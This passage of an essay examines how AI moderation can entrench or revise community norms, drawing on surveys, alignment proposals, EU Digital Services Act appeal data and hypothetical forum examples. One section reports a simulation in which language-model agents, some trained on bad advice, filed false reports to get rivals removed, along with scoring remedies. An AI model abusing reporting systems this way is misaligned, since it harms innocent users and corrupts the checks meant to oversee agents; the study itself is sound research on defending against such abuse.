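Few proposals for AI systems use exactly the standard of private, informed support, but several come close. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common practice of inferring what people value from what they choose. Many AI systems assume that a person picks an option c with a probability proportional to

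exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is how much the person expects to gain from the option and β is how reliably they choose what is best for them.

The Saudi survey shows how this can go wrong. Only 4 percent of the men had a wife working outside the home, so the odds against it were 24 to 1. A program that treated each couple's situation as the husband's free choice, with β = 1, would estimate that the average man's expected gain is lower by ln 24, or about 3.2, if his wife works outside the home. But the estimate would be the same if every man valued his wife's job at 1 and expected to lose 4.2 from his neighbours' disapproval. The men's choices alone can't separate their own preferences from their fear of disapproval, but the survey's questions could.

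Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. This requires more than majority support, so a moderation tool for the runners' forum would need standards acceptable to the people it silences as well as to the regulars.

Such negotiations are rarely practical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI systems should approximate what the affected people would agree to under ideal conditions, using shortcuts that fit the available time and computing power. This is workable for everyday decisions, but an approximation of what people would say is no longer evidence of what they think. A language model that has learned from public statements might predict that Saudi men would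 reject women working, as the men themselves predicted of each other.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for collecting people's reasons as well as their opinions. Each participant's view becomes a "values card" describing what matters to them in a particular situation. Participants then say whether one card is wiser than another for the same situation, and these comparisons form a network called the moral graph. In the runners' forum, one card might be about keeping standards high and another about helping beginners stay healthy. If people who hold the first value come to see the second as wiser, the graph would record that change, whereas a vote would record only how many people held each value. The method would need to be adapted somewhat to measure norms, because a person can think a value is wise without wanting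 anyone punished for ignoring it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gathered public input on the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several difficult requests and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

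Participants weren't asked to read the Model Spec, so the 80 percent figure doesn't mean that the public endorses 80 percent of it. The model that did the ranking had also been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible.

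The trial asked people what they individually preferred, but didn't tell them what others thought and then ask again, so it measured only part of what endorsement means here. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec an evolving document and says the company is investing in public feedback of this kind.

### When a norm shapes what people endorse

People form their opinions under the norms they live with, so asking them in private may only reveal how strongly a norm has shaped their views, as with the Sudanese women who considered the effects of infibulation normal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more generally that when a choice matters to a group, people can form their preferences by thinking about how the group would react. If so, a survey can't show what people would have wanted without the norm.

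That is true, but it is at least as much of a problem for a system that learns from punishments, because punishments come from the same people and reflect their fear as well as their opinions. A survey can also give people information to compare with their own experience. The Sudanese women might have judged the practice differently if the interviewer had told them how long urination takes other women.

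Leibo and colleagues might object that this is a step towards deciding for people what they really want. They criticise "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI system should work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. They see a risk of coercion in such ideals, since whoever defines the ideal can dismiss everyone who disagrees. But telling people how their neighbours answered a survey is a much smaller step. The researchers showed Saudi husbands a chart and let them decide, without having to imagine what wiser versions of them would want.

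Question wording also affects which view a survey finds. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. It largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but three questions about how women's work affects the family produced markedly different patterns. Someone can believe that women should be allowed to work and also that their families suffer if they do. An AI system that learned only one of those answers would misjudge what the students endorse.

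### Majorities and people nobody asked

Sometimes most people really support a harmful norm. If 82 percent of Saudi men had opposed women working outside the home, an AI system that followed the norms they endorsed would have helped keep women at home. Correcting men's false beliefs about each other's views would have made things worse by showing opponents how many other men agreed with them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose requiring agreement from everyone affected, which would protect women in this case. But it would also let people who profit from an unjust norm block any change to it, and a secret advertiser could veto the rule against secret advertising. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* avoids such vetoes by asking what people would agree to if they sought mutual benefit under ideal conditions. Someone still has to work out what that agreement would be, and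 in a real dispute each side will probably expect it to favour them.

A simpler protection is to set limits that no community can vote away. Leibo and colleagues imagine a future in which communities adapt a shared AI model to their own norms, while the company that provides it maintains basic safety limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a legal precedent: American religious groups may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. Such limits would have ruled out footbinding regardless of how many families supported it. However, they can't settle most disputes about norms, and somebody has to choose the limits. A company that does so for millions of users has a great deal of power over communities that never elected it.

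Surveys can also miss the people a norm hurts most. In Riyadh, the researchers asked men whether women should be allowed to work. That made sense for a study of what held husbands back, but it would be a poor way to decide what an AI system should tell women. Polling only a community's current members also makes a norm look more popular the more people it has driven away. In the runners' forum, such a poll would leave out beginners who had left because of the mockery.

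The remedy is to include former members and others whom the norm affects, though who counts as affected will often be part of the dispute. OpenAI admits that its trial included only people who could read English. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people can also choose among communities with different norms, but acknowledge that someone with close ties to a community may find it too hard to leave.

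### Who runs the survey

Whoever asks the questions can influence the answers and decide what to do with them. OpenAI chose the requests that participants saw, interpreted their responses and decided in internal reviews which changes to adopt. It didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company acknowledges these limits and has published the data, so others can check its interpretation, but the public couldn't overrule its decisions.

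A survey's organiser can also change the norm by announcing the result. In the Saudi job experiment, one message about what men thought nearly doubled the share of women who chose to work outside the home. The message was true, but the women had no easy way to check it. An organiser who falsely claimed majority support might have a similar effect, at least until people found out. Governments and companies will often have a stake in what such surveys find. A Saudi government fund for workforce development paid for part of the Saudi study, though this is no reason to doubt the findings, which agree with the earlier national survey.

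The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes a partial solution in which AI developers no longer select the participants. Democratic procedures would determine who sits on the panels that set standards for AI agents, much as the law governs jury selection. Rival organisations could also run their own surveys and publish their questions in advance. None of this would work well under a government that punishes dissent, because people there have good reason to doubt that any survey is anonymous.

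Even a trustworthy organiser couldn't ask about every norm. An office has hundreds of small customs, and polling people about each one would annoy them more than most of the customs do. AI systems could reasonably follow most norms without asking, as a polite guest would, and surveys could focus on norms that people punish harshly or that an AI system is about to start enforcing. If nobody has asked the members about such a norm, an AI system could still warn people about the likely punishment but leave the punishing to humans, who, unlike the system, can get tired of doing it.

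## How to keep enforced rules open to revision

Members may support a rule when software starts to enforce it but want to drop it five years later. An operator can prepare for this by reducing the penalty for breaking the rule, by having the software adjust sooner when opinions change, or by helping members who oppose the rule find each other.

The table applies several such designs to the runners' forum's norm against mentioning walking breaks. As before, a member gains 2 by breaking the norm, loses 2.5 if everyone mocks her, and loses 1 if her post is removed.

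| Design | Software's penalty | Tipping threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes every post about walking breaks | 1 | 60% |
| Software flags posts, and moderators remove half of them | 0.5 on average | 40% |
| Authors can appeal, but only by showing that they didn't break the rule | 1 | 60% |
| Software keeps pace with members' changing behaviour | Shrinks as members abandon the norm | 43% |
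| The rule has lapsed | 0 | 20% |
| Software leaves a random tenth of the posts up | 0.9 on average | 56% |
| Members can argue against the rule or leave | 1 | 60% |

The number of people ready to break a rule together matters, as well as the threshold. Arguing against the rule can change that number, even though it doesn't change the penalty for breaking it.

### Flagging instead of removing

If the software only flags posts for a person to review, moderators who lose faith in a rule can start approving flagged posts the same day, without waiting for anyone to retrain the software. Members can also read a flagged post before it is reviewed, unless the software hides it until then.

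Flagging can still make a community stricter. Suppose moderators used to come across only a tenth of the posts about walking breaks and removed half of those. The average penalty was 0.05, and the threshold was 22 percent. Once software flags every such post, the threshold rises to 40 percent, although the moderators are no less tolerant. Moderators with hundreds of flags to clear may also just agree with the software, which makes removal automatic again in practice.

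Large platforms mix human review with automated enforcement. According to Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025, YouTube's software sends some suspected violations to human reviewers and acts on others by itself.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the humans do. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared two sets of records that eight large platforms had to file for the second half of 2025: a database entry for each decision and a summary report. TikTok marked 91 percent of its entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked no entries as fully automated. X reported making nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day people posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

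### Reasons and appeals

Platforms file these records under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act generally requires a platform that removes a post, ranks it lower or suspends an account to tell the user what it did, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. The duty to disclose lower ranking matters because hiding dissent in a feed can entrench a norm without anyone noticing.

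Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may fully automate its original decision, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified independent body for free or for a small fee, but that body can't force the platform to comply. Small companies are mostly exempt from the rules on complaints and outside review.

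Many complaints succeed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that were appealed. Outside bodies side with users more often. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, overturned 52 percent of the removals in cases where it could review the content.

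Another certified body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the cases it concluded, as Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. That figure needs some care, partly because Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Also, in disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights made 66 percent of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favored the user by default.

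People are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, so none of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. On Google Shopping, sellers appealed fewer than 0.07 percent of automated actions, but Google reversed the action in 71 percent of the appeals it closed. Winning doesn't always bring a post back. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Google reported that it had implemented none of the outside verdicts that went against it.

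Appeals have a more basic weakness for a community stuck with a bad norm, because they mostly test whether a post broke the rule, not whether the rule is good. Under the Act, a platform must reverse its decision if the post was neither illegal nor against its terms, or if the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. A runner who did mention her walking breaks, and who thinks the ban is silly, can't easily appeal on either ground. She could argue that the Act also requires the platform to respect freedom of expression when it applies its terms. But platforms write those terms themselves, and the European Commission says that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced them rather than the law.

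Appeals are better at stopping software from applying a rule too broadly than at getting the rule removed. They could do more to change rules if the appeal form had a second box for people who admit breaking the rule but want it changed, and if the operator published how many people ticked it.

### False reports and persistent objectors

Operators have good reasons to limit reports and complaints, because some people and AI agents abuse them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that competed to market products on social media, win users for rival chatbots or catch fish in a shared lake. Each setting had norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report violators. Half of the agents in each group were well-behaved. The others either ran on a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure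 code, or had instructions to win at all costs, in some versions by abusing the reporting system.

In the simplest version, a single report was enough to remove an agent from the competition. The badly trained agents exploited this by filing false reports against rivals, although their training had not involved reporting. In the social media and chatbot settings, well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the others. In the lake setting, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest.

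Ye and Steinhardt then tried several remedies. The most dependable one gives each agent a reliability score,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a checking model has confirmed, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how heavily rejections count. A new agent starts at 2/3. When agents report a rival, their scores add up, and the checking model looks at the rival's behaviour only once the total reaches 2/3. Each rejected report counts more heavily than the last and takes more accurate reports to offset, so an agent can't keep making up for false reports with accurate ones.

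This halved wrongful removals compared with the simplest version, at the same rate of correct removals. It also ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. A harsher remedy, which removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, often did better against agents instructed to abuse reporting, but in one combination it did worse than chance.

Such penalties seem likely to fall on persistent dissenters too, though Ye and Steinhardt didn't test this, since their norms never changed. Suppose a runner reports ten secret advertisements and the checker confirms them all. She also reports five members for mocking someone who took walking breaks, but the rules allow mockery, so the checker rejects those reports. With k = 3, her score falls to 12/58, or about 0.21, compared with 0.67 if each rejection counted only as much as a confirmation. Her next report about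 advertising would also carry less weight, so objecting to one norm would have reduced her influence over another. The harsher remedy would have removed her after her first report about mockery.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from users who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. Platforms must judge each case individually and consider the user's intention where they can identify it, which gives sincere objectors some protection. In the first half of 2025, Google imposed 40,355 such suspensions on Google Shopping.

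Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1.65 million suspensions across large platforms in the following six months, mostly at YouTube. That total is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier statement that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to complain. Neither figure separates suspended users who were objecting to a rule from those who were sending junk. An operator could reduce the risk to dissenters by collecting objections to rules separately, without letting them affect anyone's score, and by disregarding old rejections.

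### Training on fresh human judgements

Software that trains on its own removals can turn a divided opinion into a ban and then hide later changes in opinion. To avoid this, an operator can regularly ask people to judge a random sample of posts without showing them the software's decisions.

Suppose the forum's moderators would now remove only 30 percent of sarcastic replies, but the software still removes them all. Out of 1,000 sarcastic replies, the operator sends 100 to the moderators. They remove about 30, and chance would rarely push that number below 21 or above 39. A classifier trained on those 100 judgements gives sarcasm a score of about 0.3, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so it stops removing sarcastic replies. If the operator adds the software's other 900 removals to the training data, the score is 0.93 and the removals continue. The sample therefore corrects the rule only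 if the operator keeps the software's own decisions out of the training data.

Google already does part of this. It trains software on content that people have reviewed, and it measures the accuracy of automated decisions on Google Maps by having people judge a random sample of contributions. In the first half of 2025, these decisions were right 88 percent of the time overall and 72 percent in Maltese.

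"Right" here means the software agreed with the human reviewers. If those reviewers apply a written policy, they will keep finding violations long after the public has stopped caring about them. Fresh judgements from moderators would likewise keep the software matched to the moderators' views, which may be the last to change. The operator could send some of the sample to ordinary members and ask them privately whether each post should stay up.

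### Rules that expire

A rule could lapse after a year unless members vote to renew it. People who want to keep the rule would have to make the effort, and forgotten rules would disappear instead of staying on a list where software could start enforcing them again. Expiry dates would be easy to add to a tool like Rules Hub, where moderators already turn on automatic enforcement rule by rule. Everyone would also know when the software will stop enforcing a rule, so members who want to discuss walking breaks could all start on the same day.

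The vote would have to be secret, or members who mock others out of fear would probably vote out of fear too. It could then work like the poll in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, which helped most societies drop their old norm.

Turnout could be a problem, because the keenest enforcers will always vote, while other members may ignore a yearly ballot on thirty rules or renew them all without reading them. Useful rules could also lapse through neglect, so a ban on threats should probably stay until members vote to remove it. And when a rule expires, the software stops enforcing it, but members can still mock people who take walking breaks.

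### Random exemptions

If software removes every post about walking breaks, nobody can react to one. The operator can leave up a random tenth of these posts to find out whether readers mock, like or ignore them. Each post left up then counts as ten when the operator estimates how members would have reacted to all the posts.

An operator who wants to detect a dying norm should exempt some posts that would do little harm, which rules out threats, even if the software is certain that they break a rule. Software that has learned a strong norm will be almost certain that a post about walking breaks violates it, even if members no longer care, so exempting only the posts the software is unsure about would leave that post out.

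Random exemptions are also unfair. Two runners can write the same thing, and only one of them loses her post. The other may be widely mocked for the sake of someone else's experiment. Some of the people mocking her may secretly agree with her, so anonymous ratings would show what readers think better than public replies do.

Exempting scattered authors from enforcement does little to help members abandon a norm together, because each exempted author still faces mockery from nearly everyone. Suspending enforcement across a whole forum for a randomly chosen month would let members respond to each other and would be fairer to individuals.

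### Room to argue and freedom to leave

To change a rule, members must be able to criticise it without the software treating the criticism as a violation. The two can be hard to tell apart. Google exempts educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, but acknowledges that algorithms can't always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage. A forum could avoid the problem by setting aside one discussion thread where the software enforces only the bans on serious harm. Two thirds of the members, enough to pass the 60 percent threshold, could then use the thread to agree on a day to start posting about walking breaks.

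Some evidence suggests that discussion helps communities settle on rules. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities that restricted AI-generated content (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2025). The moderators had no reliable way to detect such content, but they limited the disruption it caused somewhat by working with members to clarify the norms. This evidence comes from the moderators' own accounts, though, and letting members overturn an existing rule is harder than explaining a new one to them.

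Members who post in a protected thread can still face disapproval from other members. Someone who defends walking breaks there will look like a person who takes them, so the thread should allow anonymous posts. But anonymity would also help a shoe seller promote his shop while pretending to argue for the right to advertise. Moderators can also ignore the thread, unless enough signatures force a vote.

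Members who can't get a rule changed can start a rival forum. Reddit's communities already differ in their rules. Lloyd and colleagues searched the rules of English-language subreddits and found rules about AI in 4 percent of all subreddits and in 20 percent of the largest ones. So people who dislike such a rule can probably find a community without it, but these figures don't show that anyone has moved for that reason or that moderators have relaxed a rule to keep members.

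Leaving the forum can entrench the norm for those who stay. Suppose 65 of the forum's 100 members are ready to break the norm together, enough to pass the 60 percent threshold. If 15 of them leave, only 50 of the remaining 85 are ready, or 59 percent, and the norm survives. Moving to a rival forum helps little if the platform runs the same software on both.

### The same stability protects good and bad norms

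Many of these designs would also make the norm against secret advertising easier to overturn. With the same numbers, automatic removal raises that norm's threshold from 20 to 60 percent too, and most members would welcome that. People follow a useful norm partly because they expect others to enforce it next month, which they can't be sure of if the rule might be gone by then.

Hadfield and Weingast's example of the seller and two buyers gives a rough idea of how much doubt a norm can survive. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. A boycott by that buyer loses him 40.5, and the other buyer's boycott would lose him another 40.5. Now suppose the rule may lapse first, in which case the other buyer won't join in. If the chance that she still joins is s, the seller expects to lose

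40.5(1 + s),

so cheating doesn't pay as long as s is above about 36 percent. This norm could survive quite a lot of talk about repeal. But suppose delivering the goods properly cost the seller 60 instead of 55. Cheating would then save him 60, and each boycott would lose him only 36, because he would make less profit on each sale. With those numbers, s would have to be above about 67 percent. A norm that only just deters cheating can't withstand much uncertainty, however useful it is.

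Quick updating carries a similar risk. If software retrains every night, advertisers could flood the forum until it treats advertising as normal. In the clean-up game, groups whose classifiers never stopped learning lost a useful norm. Freezing the classifiers would have preserved a harmful norm as effectively as a useful one.

The software can't tell the two kinds of norm apart by how people behave, so no single speed of updating suits both. It could respond slowly to what members do and quickly to what they say in private. A flood of advertisements would then change little, but a secret vote to allow posts about walking breaks could take effect the next day. This works only if members trust the ballot and nobody can stuff it with fake accounts.

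The right amount of stability also depends on what happens if the community makes a mistake. A month without the ban on threats could do serious harm, while a month of posts about walking breaks would at worst bore some people, and the forum could then bring the rule back. It therefore makes sense to require a larger majority or a longer delay before dropping rules that prevent serious harm, and to suspend other rules more readily on a trial basis. But it is hard to decide which rules prevent serious harm. Families who bound their daughters' feet did so to protect the girls' marriage prospects, and many would probably have counted footbinding among those rules.
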